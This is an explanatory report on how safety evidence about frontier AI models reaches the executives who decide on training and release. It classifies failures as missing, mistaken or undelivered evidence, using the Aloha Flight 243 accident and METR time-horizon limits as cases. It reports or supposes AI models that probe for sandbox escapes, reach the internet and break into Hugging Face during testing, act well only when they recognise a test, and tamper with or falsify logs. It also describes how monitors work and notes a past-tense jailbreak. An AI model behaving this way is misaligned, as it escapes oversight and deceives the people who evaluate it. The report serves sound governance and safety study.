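# Missing, mistaken and undelivered safety evidence in AI development

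## How safety evidence reaches the people who decide

Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have to judge several times whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. The people who make these judgements seldom observe the model themselves. They depend on safety evidence, meaning test results, observations and arguments that bear on how dangerous a system is. Other people collect this evidence, interpret it and pass it up to them, increasingly with help from AI models.

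OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have published their procedures for getting safety evidence to the people who decide. These documents describe who should see what, and when, but they don't prove that the companies follow the procedures.

In a hypothetical case, a company is training a new model by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. One task is a hacking exercise inside a sandbox, a computer environment with no connection to the internet. The model gets a middling score, but the log of the run contains a few dozen lines in which it looks for a way out of the sandbox. Those lines are evidence about what the model tends to do, and they may well matter more than the score, which is evidence about what it can do, but somebody has to notice them.

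### Where a finding starts

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, requires a set of automated tests for every model in scope before deployment. Staff can add slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) or laboratory studies by outside groups. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It still treats the result as a minimum, because someone with better tools may later draw more capability from the same model.

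Monitoring means watching a model's behaviour as it trains or works. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI starts with probes that detect patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person should step in. In one case in September 2026, a human responder was looking at an alert less than twenty minutes after the problem began. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing cost of the new monitoring at about 20%.

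Much of what the monitors read is the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that is easier to monitor because it writes down its intention to cheat. In the invented case, the chain of thought might explain the escape attempt, which the score doesn't. If the model wrote that it wanted to find the answer file, the attempt looks like cheating. If it wrote that the network seemed to be down, it may only have been debugging. If it wrote nothing on the subject, the researcher has to guess.

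### From the researcher to the chief executive

The researcher's interpretation matters because the company has promised to act on it. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will manage severe risks as its models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and noted that most such risk management remains voluntary. Many of the promises depend on capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability that call for extra precautions.

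OpenAI has two such levels. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance, and the safeguards must also cover its development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

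The test score goes into what OpenAI calls a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how a reader interprets it. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. In the invented case, if the middling score falls short of the warning level OpenAI set beforehand, the committee may recommend nothing further. The lines about the way out of the sandbox reach the committee by this route only if whoever compiled the report thought them worth including.

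When the committee finds that a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, which protections guard against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. That person also appoints the committee's members and can act without waiting for them. A committee of the board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so some of these arrangements may change.

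At Anthropic, safety evidence reaches decision-makers in a document called a Risk Report. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weak points in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for training and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, hear of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

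A safety case brings test results and other evidence together into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that AI developers could soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. A safety case should make the escape attempt harder to pass over, provided its author has heard about it, because the author has to explain why the model is safe in spite of it.

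### What regulators and the public see

The public usually learns about test results from a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic separately publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must judge the overall level of risk and say whether the benefits justify it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy by the research group GovAI, points out that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that it finds the risk from the whole industry unacceptable, even when it decides to proceed. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold some material back. OpenAI may redact or summarise its published results to protect intellectual property or safety, while Anthropic promises to acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

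Some safety evidence reaches governments because the law requires it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. According to CIO Dive, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes developers disclose how they manage risk, and the EU's code of practice calls for technical documentation that officials can review. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to TensorFeed. Under OpenAI's framework, staff first decide whether an event is a safety incident, then investigate its cause and extent and determine whether the law requires a report. An escape attempt that never got past the sandbox could go unreported if staff decide that it wasn't a safety incident or that the law doesn't require a report.

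Outside assessors who work inside the company are a newer route for safety evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four research groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro reported that the groups would get access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each evaluation requires. It also reported that METR would examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply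 because a finding is unfavourable.

### The decisions and who takes them

Four decisions depend on all this evidence. Under the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, they fall to the following people and bodies.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue a training run | Chief executive or designate; the Safety Advisory Group may review the question | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
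| Use a model inside the company | Chief executive or designate, after a safety review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; a later Risk Report may re-examine the decision |
| Release a model | Chief executive or designate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role |
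| Tell a government | OpenAI OpCo LLC answers for California, OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU | Separate compliance documents cover the legal duties |

The chief executive appears in most of the boxes. The last few steps of the path are therefore unusually important, because a finding that everyone in the safety team knows about changes little until it reaches one or two people. The entry on governments is different because OpenAI names the legal entities responsible for compliance, but not the people inside them who decide.

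OpenAI has used its power to stop work on its models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. The company then restarted some smaller runs but kept the largest planned one on hold. In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra. For stops that cannot wait for a committee to meet, the company has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

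Employees can also receive and report safety information outside the normal chain. Anthropic gives unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 staff and accepts anonymous reports of breaches of its policy. Staff can send these reports to at least one executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's reporting line. Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern or request a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, though access to highly sensitive information is limited.

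### Why use inside the company matters

A model can do damage well before its release, which gets most of the attention. IT之家 reported that once OpenAI's staff start working with a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. Waiting until then to first check a model may be too late, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 did so during a test.

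Anthropic adds a less obvious reason, which is that AI systems a company uses heavily could influence how it trains and deploys their successors, and could tamper with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those systems are safe. The model would then be part of the process that carries evidence from the log to the researcher. This is technically plausible, since AI reviewers at OpenAI already help decide which transcripts a person looks at.

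Outsiders see less of models that are used only inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already analysed publicly. The model may therefore have been in use for weeks before the analysis is published.

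### Where the path can break

If the chief executive in the invented case approves the model without knowing about its interest in leaving the sandbox, the process for informing the executive could have failed at any of three points.

Decision-makers may lack a safety finding because nobody made one. The company may never have run the relevant exercise, or may have run it without keeping a log for researchers to interpret. Bengio and colleagues describe a broader "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers can act early and risk entrenching measures that do not work, or wait for better data and risk leaving society exposed.

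A safety finding may be wrong. A researcher may conclude that a model was fixing a network fault when it was trying to escape, or the model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a Cold Takes essay for general readers, compares the difficulty to that of catching Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while he ran a sophisticated doping operation. If a model shows less deception after retraining, its developers may have made it more honest or better at hiding its deception, and they can't tell which from the improved score alone.

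A correct finding can also be known within the company but not reach the person with the power to delay the model before launch. A researcher might read the log correctly and tell a colleague, but the Capabilities Report leaves the finding out because the score was unremarkable. Or the report might include the finding on a page that the committee doesn't read until a week after the launch.

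## Missing, mistaken and undelivered evidence defined

In the invented sandbox case, it is easy to tell whether a finding was missing, mistaken or undelivered. Real cases are harder because some people in a company may know about a finding while others do not. A researcher might read the log of the escape attempt on Monday and tell her team. The company might then release the model on Wednesday, before the chief executive hears about the attempt on Thursday, and the board might never hear about it. In that case, there is no single answer to whether the company "knew" about the attempt when it released the model.

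To classify evidence as missing, mistaken or undelivered, one has to specify a safety question, a decision-maker and a date. The safety question might be whether a model will try to leave its test environment when it gets the chance. The decision-maker is a person or body able to stop, delay or restrict the model's training, internal use or release. The date is usually the day they decided.

Safety evidence is missing if nobody has evidence that would settle the safety question. It is mistaken if the decision-maker confidently relies on evidence that points to a false conclusion. It is undelivered if someone has sound evidence but it reaches the decision-maker too late, in a form they can't use, or not at all. If the decision-maker understands sound evidence but sets it aside, the evidence is overridden, and the decision-maker isn't ignorant.

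Three questions, in this order, separate the cases:

1. Did anyone hold sound evidence on the safety question at that date?
2. Did it reach this decision-maker in time and in a usable form?
3. What did the decision-maker believe, and how confidently?

Belief comes last because it is the hardest to establish. An investigator can check whether a log existed and who opened it, but has to rely largely on an executive's account of what he believed at the time.

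| Did sound evidence exist? | Did it reach the decision-maker? | What the decision-maker believed | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | – | Had no view, or thought the question open | Missing |
| No | – | Trusted other evidence and was confident of a false answer | Missing and mistaken |
| Yes | No | Had no view, or thought the question open | Undelivered |
| Yes | No | Trusted other evidence and was confident of a false answer | Undelivered and mistaken |
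| Yes | Yes | Misread it, or trusted contrary evidence, and was confident of a false answer | Mistaken |
| Yes | Yes | Understood the danger and went ahead | Overridden |

Mistaken evidence appears alongside the other kinds because it describes what the decision-maker believed, while "missing" and "undelivered" describe where the sound evidence was. The difference matters because a chief executive who knows that nobody has tested for escape can wait for a test, but one with a reassuring score sees no reason to wait. Someone who feels sure without any evidence is complacent, and this is still a case of missing evidence.

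Evidence can be sound without being conclusive. The few dozen lines in the invented log should worry an informed reader, but they don't prove that the model would escape if it could. If the research team never shares them outside the team, then weak but sound evidence is undelivered and conclusive evidence is missing, and a complete inquiry would record both.

### Turner, Smithson and Downer

The British sociologist Barry Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three major disasters. He found that trouble had built up over years while people failed to notice events that didn't fit their beliefs about the hazard. He called this the incubation period. According to the retrospective *Barry Turner*, his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters* sorted the reasons into four groups: rigid beliefs, difficulty in handling information,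 precautions that were outdated or that nobody followed, and a reluctance to fear the worst. Rigid beliefs could lead an organisation to dismiss complaints from outsiders or to concentrate on a decoy problem that hid a bigger one.

Turner's groups are based on why people missed something, whereas the three kinds of ignorance are based on where the evidence stopped, so one group can lead to more than one kind. A rigid belief that a model can't escape might lead a company not to test for escape (missing), to explain away a log that shows one (mistaken) or to ignore an outside researcher who has seen it happen (undelivered). Poor information handling mostly produces undelivered evidence. Reluctance to fear the worst is harder to classify, because Turner included people who saw things going wrong and took no action, and some of them may have fully understood the danger.

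Turner also observed that powerful organisations can specify which hazards they recognise. Who judges whether somebody is ignorant therefore matters too, and the psychologist Michael Smithson includes the person judging in his definition in *Ignorance*. He proposes that one person is ignorant from another's viewpoint if the first disagrees with, or seems unaware of, ideas that the second considers at least potentially valid. In a safety inquiry, the person judging is usually an investigator writing after the event.

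Smithson's taxonomy, first published in 1989, has two main branches. "Error" covers distorted and incomplete beliefs, and "irrelevance" covers things people ignore because they think them off topic, forbidden or impossible to decide. Distortion corresponds roughly to mistaken evidence. Incompleteness includes absence of information, but Smithson doesn't divide absence further, so the taxonomy doesn't separate a test that nobody ran from a report that nobody forwarded. The two look the same to a chief executive, and an investigator has to look at the whole organisation to tell them apart. A list by Ann Kerwin, which SysCoI's *Taxonomies of the unknown* (2019) reprinted, comes closer to making this distinction. Besides known unknowns, unknown unknowns and error, it includes the things we do not know we know. Kerwin meant tacit knowledge, but if "we" is a company, the phrase describes undelivered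 evidence quite well.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), John Downer challenged the assumption, which he found in Turner and most of his successors, that disasters give warnings someone could in principle have heeded. Engineers can't reproduce the whole world in a laboratory, so they use theories to choose which variables to test, and they trust those theories partly because of earlier tests. A false belief can therefore have the same kind of support as a true one and be indistinguishable from it until the machine fails. Downer called a failure caused this way an "epistemic accident", which happens because a technical assumption proves wrong even though people had good reasons to hold it.

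Downer distinguished epistemic accidents from the "normal accidents" of the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which trivial faults combine by bad luck, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. That exact combination of faults will probably never recur, but an epistemic accident probably will, because every machine built on the same assumption has the same weakness. Downer expected epistemic accidents to be more common in novel technologies that stretch existing theory. In his later book *Rational Accidents*, he argues that even the most rigorous assessments can contain undetectable errors.

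Downer distinguishes accidents mainly by whether they were avoidable. Mistaken evidence includes his blameless errors, but it also includes careless ones, such as a researcher's failure to read past the first page of a log. His argument also makes it harder to decide whether anyone held sound evidence, since people may be unable to tell sound evidence from unsound until after the accident. The best available standard is what an informed person could reasonably have concluded at the time. Turner similarly warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. This standard won't resolve every case, as Downer's main example shows.

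### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying from Hilo to Honolulu lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed on Maui, but a flight attendant who had been standing where the roof tore away died.

Boeing had expected a torn fuselage to lose pressure in a controlled way. Metal strips called tear straps divided the skin into ten-inch panels. A crack that reached a strap would turn, opening a flap of skin that released the pressure. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. To test it, Boeing drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and a flap opened as intended. Boeing also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice as many cycles as the aircraft was planned to fly, and found no major cracks.

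The aircraft that failed was nineteen years old, had made almost 90,000 flights and had always operated in salty air. On early 737s, the glue that joined the overlapping skin panels often bonded poorly. Moisture got in and corroded the metal, the rivets took loads meant for the glue, and tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes, which engineers call multiple-site damage. These cracks could suddenly link up into one too long for the tear straps to stop. Boeing's test section had probably been well glued originally, according to *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents.

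Downer considers this an epistemic accident. In this report's terms, the designers' evidence was both missing and mistaken. It was missing because nobody had shown how an old, badly glued fuselage would break apart, and mistaken because the designers thought they knew this from good tests of a different fuselage.

The NTSB, however, thought that Aloha had enough information to find and repair the damage. The airline had discovered a 7.5-inch crack on another of its 737s, along the same joint that later failed. It knew of a 1972 Boeing bulletin on inspecting and repairing these joints, which Boeing had upgraded to an alert in 1987. Aloha itself had reported the first case of fatigue cracking in such a joint, in 1984.

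Much of the disagreement disappears once the safety question is specified. People had plenty of sound evidence that the joints were deteriorating and needed repair. Their evidence that the skin would still flap open safely if a joint gave way was less sound, although several tests and years of flying had seemed to confirm that belief. *Boeing 737-200*, a page on the accident by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the history of corrosion and cracking as widely known but its implications as not fully understood.

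Even the evidence on flapping had begun to change before the accident. In October 1987, Boeing found multiple-site cracking during continued fatigue tests on the rear body of a 737. This is hard to reconcile with Downer's statement that Boeing had retested an old airframe and that it performed just as the calculations predicted, unless he meant a different test. Boeing then had at least a sign that its earlier results might not apply to ageing aircraft. It had about six months before the accident to work out what the sign meant, which may or may not have been enough.

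The classification also depends on who is making the decision. Aloha's managers had Boeing's bulletin and, from November 1987, an evaluation in which Boeing noted the deteriorated condition of their most heavily used 737s. For them the evidence was largely mistaken. Maintenance staff saw corrosion so often that they came to treat it as normal, much as NASA staff had come to accept warning signs before the loss of the shuttle Challenger.

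Boeing's evaluation was undelivered evidence for the FAA inspector responsible for Aloha, who never saw it because Boeing preferred to discuss it only with the airline. An FAA inspection team had visited the airline in December 1987, but it looked mainly at manuals and records, and none of its findings concerned the structure of the aircraft.

The pilots could still have refused to fly that day. A passenger noticed a long crack near the door as she boarded, in the last few minutes when a warning could have made a difference. She told nobody until afterwards, so her observation was also undelivered.

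The NTSB's report, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, named the airline's failure to detect the damage as the probable cause, with contributions from the FAA and from Boeing's failure to fix the joint permanently. The airline maintained that it had complied fully with the rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*, and one board member wanted to spread the responsibility more widely. Downer conceded that knowledgeable readers might prefer a conventional explanation, and called the case "illustrative more than evidential". That seems right, because his concept fits the engineers who certified the fuselage much better than it fits the people who were running and inspecting the fleet in 1988.

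### Hard cases

When a company records logs that nobody reads, the evidence in them is better treated as undelivered than as missing if staff could have found and understood the relevant lines with the tools they had. The evidence was recorded but never reached a reader. If the lines lay among millions of others and no method available at the time could have picked them out, the evidence was missing, because nobody could have used it.

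An alert can also reach someone who misjudges it. Suppose a monitor flags the escape attempt and the engineer on duty attributes the alert to a network fault. If she has the authority to stop the run, she is a decision-maker, and for her the evidence is mistaken. The evidence is undelivered for a chief executive who hears nothing about it. If he instead relies on a weekly summary that lists the alert as a false alarm, the evidence is both undelivered and mistaken for him, because he has received a wrong conclusion about the log instead of the log itself.

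When a reader receives a report but doesn't understand it, the evidence is mistaken if a competent person in that job could have understood the report in the time available. Otherwise, the evidence is undelivered, because the report wasn't in a usable form.

Aviation has an example of the unusable kind. In 1987, the FAA ordered airlines to repair cracked 737 joints according to Boeing's bulletin. FAA staff meant airlines to fit a different type of rivet throughout any panel joint where they found a crack, but Aloha Airlines followed the ordinary repair manual and left the remaining old rivets in place. The NTSB judged the instructions inexact and open to misinterpretation. They were part of an order, not a test result, but readers could misinterpret a vague system card or Capabilities Report in the same way.

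If a company chooses not to run a test, the result counts as missing, whatever the motive. People often prefer not to know things, for example because they expect the knowledge to be traumatic or dangerous (Integration and Implementation Insights, 2016). De Villiers (2025), in *Ignorantics*, offers a taxonomy of deliberate and unconscious ignorance in organisations. The categories of missing, mistaken and undelivered evidence don't separate the two, which makes it harder to assign blame, because avoiding a test is worse than failing to think of it.

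Investigators can recover some of what is lost by asking why the company skipped the test. If a researcher argued in writing that the model would probably fail, that argument is itself safety evidence. A manager who understood the argument and cancelled the test anyway overrode that evidence.

It makes sense to count only people, organisations and the records they keep as holders of evidence, and not a model that conceals what it did. Counting the model would turn almost every hidden flaw into undelivered evidence. If the model deletes the only copy of the log, the evidence is missing. If it leaves a false record that convinces the staff, the evidence is mistaken. If a separate monitoring model catches the deception and puts a flag in a queue that nobody opens, the evidence is undelivered, because the company holds the flag.

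Finally, a decision-maker may receive a warning and override it. This counts as overriding only if they understood the warning and how much weight it deserved. An executive who gets a warning from one team and an all-clear from another, and wrongly believes the all-clear, has relied on mistaken evidence. Smithson reports that people often regard conflicting information as worse than other kinds of uncertainty, especially when experts disagree.

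Motives are often mixed. Boeing's 1987 alert called for inspections of all the lap joints on the early 737s, but the FAA required them for only one pair, which didn't include the joint that later failed on Flight 243. An FAA employee testified that the agency had looked at statistics suggesting that the chosen joints were more likely to crack, and had also considered how much work a wider inspection would take. This testimony partly supports two explanations. The FAA may have relied on mistaken evidence, because the statistics persuaded it that the other joints were safe, or it may have overridden a warning, because it accepted that they might be dangerous but thought the inspections were too much work.

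Overriding a warning isn't always wrong. Downer remarks that if nobody could fly until every disagreement was resolved, nobody would ever fly. A chief executive who understands a risk may accept it reasonably or recklessly, and in neither case would sending the report again help. But anyone who regrets such a decision has a motive to say the warning never arrived, so records of who received what, and when, are worth keeping even in companies where everybody trusts each other.

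### Do the kinds overlap too much?

A sceptic could find all three kinds in Flight 243, along with something close to an overridden warning, and conclude that the categories don't separate one failure from another. If most serious failures are like this one, assigning each to a single category would be arbitrary.

The terms classify breaks in the path that evidence takes, and one event can contain several breaks. This answers the objection only if the breaks are separable, meaning that someone could repair one and leave the others as they were. At Aloha they were fairly separable. If Boeing had shared its evaluation with the FAA's inspector, he would have learned that the fleet was in poor condition, but he could still have believed that torn skin would flap open safely. If Boeing's engineers had corrected that belief, the passenger might still have walked past the crack without mentioning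 it.

The reply works less well where one break causes another. Boeing expected any serious crack in the skin to be obvious, so it left the skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft, although other manufacturers included theirs. Its mistaken belief about how the fuselage would fail kept people from collecting the evidence that might have corrected it. Counting these as two independent failures would exaggerate how much went wrong, but treating the lack of inspections as the whole problem would leave out its cause.

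Counting breaks is also unreliable because people find them by searching the files after a disaster, when they usually turn up a memo that somebody should have read. Perrow complained, in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and not similar ones that didn't. Inspectors who checked Aloha's other 737s after the accident found bulging skin, popped rivets or similar damage on almost every one, though only one of the airline's 737s had come apart in the air. Unread warnings may likewise be common in organisations that never have an accident.

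The division is thus better for explaining how a particular decision went wrong than for classifying incidents. Anyone who claims that one kind is the most common in an industry has to say whose decisions they are counting, and whether they include every failure they find or only those that would have changed the decision if corrected.

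## Missing evidence about AI safety

Safety evidence can be missing for four reasons. There may be no valid test for the property in question, or a test may exist that nobody has run on this model or in this setting. The model may have become too capable for the test to measure the property. Or the people who could find out may not want to, and if the company doesn't want the answer, neither running a test nor inventing one helps much. Running an existing test may take two weeks, while inventing a valid one can take years.

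### Properties that nobody can test

Researchers can check whether a model solves a hacking exercise, but they have no comparable way to check that it will never do a particular harmful thing. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability. Computer scientists can't yet offer that kind of assurance about AI systems. The tools for studying a model's internal workings rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. The Centre for Future Generations, a policy research group, goes further in *We have no science of safe AI* and calls safe AI an unsolved scientific problem.

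Some capabilities are also hard to test. In autumn 2026 METR, one of the research groups now embedded at OpenAI, tried to establish how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it. They had plenty of data but no agreed way to estimate the speedup from it.

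Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Conclusive evidence was missing both for Anthropic's executives and for a legislator considering whether to restrict this kind of research. For the legislator, the suggestive evidence was also undelivered.

A test with a sensible name may still measure the wrong thing. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, and they argue that a score can improve while the property it stands for remains uncertain. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks (standardised tests), which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

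### Tests that nobody ran

METR estimates AI models' "time horizons", meaning how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In early September 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. METR runs each model on each task six times, for roughly a thousand runs per model, and reviewers then check for cheating. This usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR doesn't promise to cover every model and publishes a figure only when it is confident in it, so a missing figure doesn't prove that nobody ran the test.

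More money might not close such gaps quickly. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers. She was more worried that the number of people able to evaluate AI systems independently was growing too slowly.

Developers can also test a model in one setting and use it in another, or monitor only some of its work. OpenAI, for example, did not monitor research workloads before the Hugging Face attack. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A company that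 changes a chatbot's tone after safety testing may therefore know little about the version its customers use.

### The ceiling on Claude Mythos Preview

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It put the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite were that long.

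METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. For most of them METR pays experts to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the length of the task. In a simple form, the chance of completing a task of length t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

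where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. To locate h with any precision, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails.

With very few long tasks, models whose time horizons differ fivefold can get the same results by chance. Suppose β is 1 and there are five independent tasks of exactly 16 hours. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours has a 56% chance of completing each one, and a model with a horizon of 100 hours has an 86% chance. The weaker model will complete at least four of the five about 26% of the time, and the stronger one will complete three or fewer about 14% of the time.

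Running a task more times shows how a model does on that task, but gives little evidence about how it does on other tasks of the same length. When METR repeatedly gave GPT-5 tasks close to its time horizon, the model completed about a third of them every time and failed another third every time.

"At least" is also slightly misleading. Sixteen hours is the point above which METR considers measurements from this suite unreliable, not a proven minimum, since the interval starts at 8.5 hours. The interval even includes the roughly 12 hours METR had estimated for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, although comparing the two models task by task would be a fairer way to decide which is better.

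The human times add more uncertainty. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that METR's analysis treated all these times as exact. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 16 hours into about 7 or 37. The growth rate was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

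Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated to a time horizon of 87 hours, well above the top of METR's interval. The blog also pointed out that Mythos Preview had completed two of three Anthropic research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours, but three tasks are too few to support much of a conclusion.

Another problem with extrapolation is that equal steps on the time scale may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The suite has too few tasks of around 50 hours to show how difficulty relates to time at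 that length.

In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents a new set of METR measurements. The set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the tasks require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

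The new suite lets METR measure stronger models, but the old suite's result is still only "at least 16 hours". Changing the tasks can also change what is being measured. In January the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because METR had changed the suite. Longer tasks are also more expensive, because timing a 100-hour task properly means paying several experts for 100 hours each.

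Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that they no longer separated the best models well. A perfect score on a test of hacking ability shows that a model is at least as dangerous as the test can measure, while a perfect score on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests shows only that those requests were too easy to refuse.

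### When nobody wants to know

AI developers have clear incentives to avoid looking for evidence of safety problems, though it is difficult for outsiders to prove that a developer did so deliberately. Bengio and colleagues point out that many AI harms fall on people other than the developer, and that a company that delays a release for more tests can lose customers to a less careful one. A company that expects a bad result to cause a delay therefore has a reason not to look for one, and a duty to disclose the result may strengthen that reason.

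Whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks is a plausible current example of missing evidence, since few outsiders have assessed it. Bengio and colleagues give fairly innocent reasons, such as the newness of the frameworks and the lack of standard audits. Still, a company that badly wanted to know could have commissioned an audit before a standard one existed.

The frameworks also focus on a few dangers, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and less on unlawful surveillance and fake intimate images. Companies may have judged these other harms less serious, or may address them in other policies, so the narrow focus alone does not show that executives preferred not to know.

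### Gaps that people have and haven't noticed

METR put its warning about the 16-hour limit on the chart, where a decision-maker can take it into account. Most people discover an unnoticed gap in the evidence only when somebody fills it. For example, researchers found that they could get past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Before that, a developer whose model had excellent scores for refusing present-tense requests would have had no reason to think anything was missing. If the developer confidently concluded that the model would refuse harmful requests however people worded them, its evidence was mistaken as well as missing.

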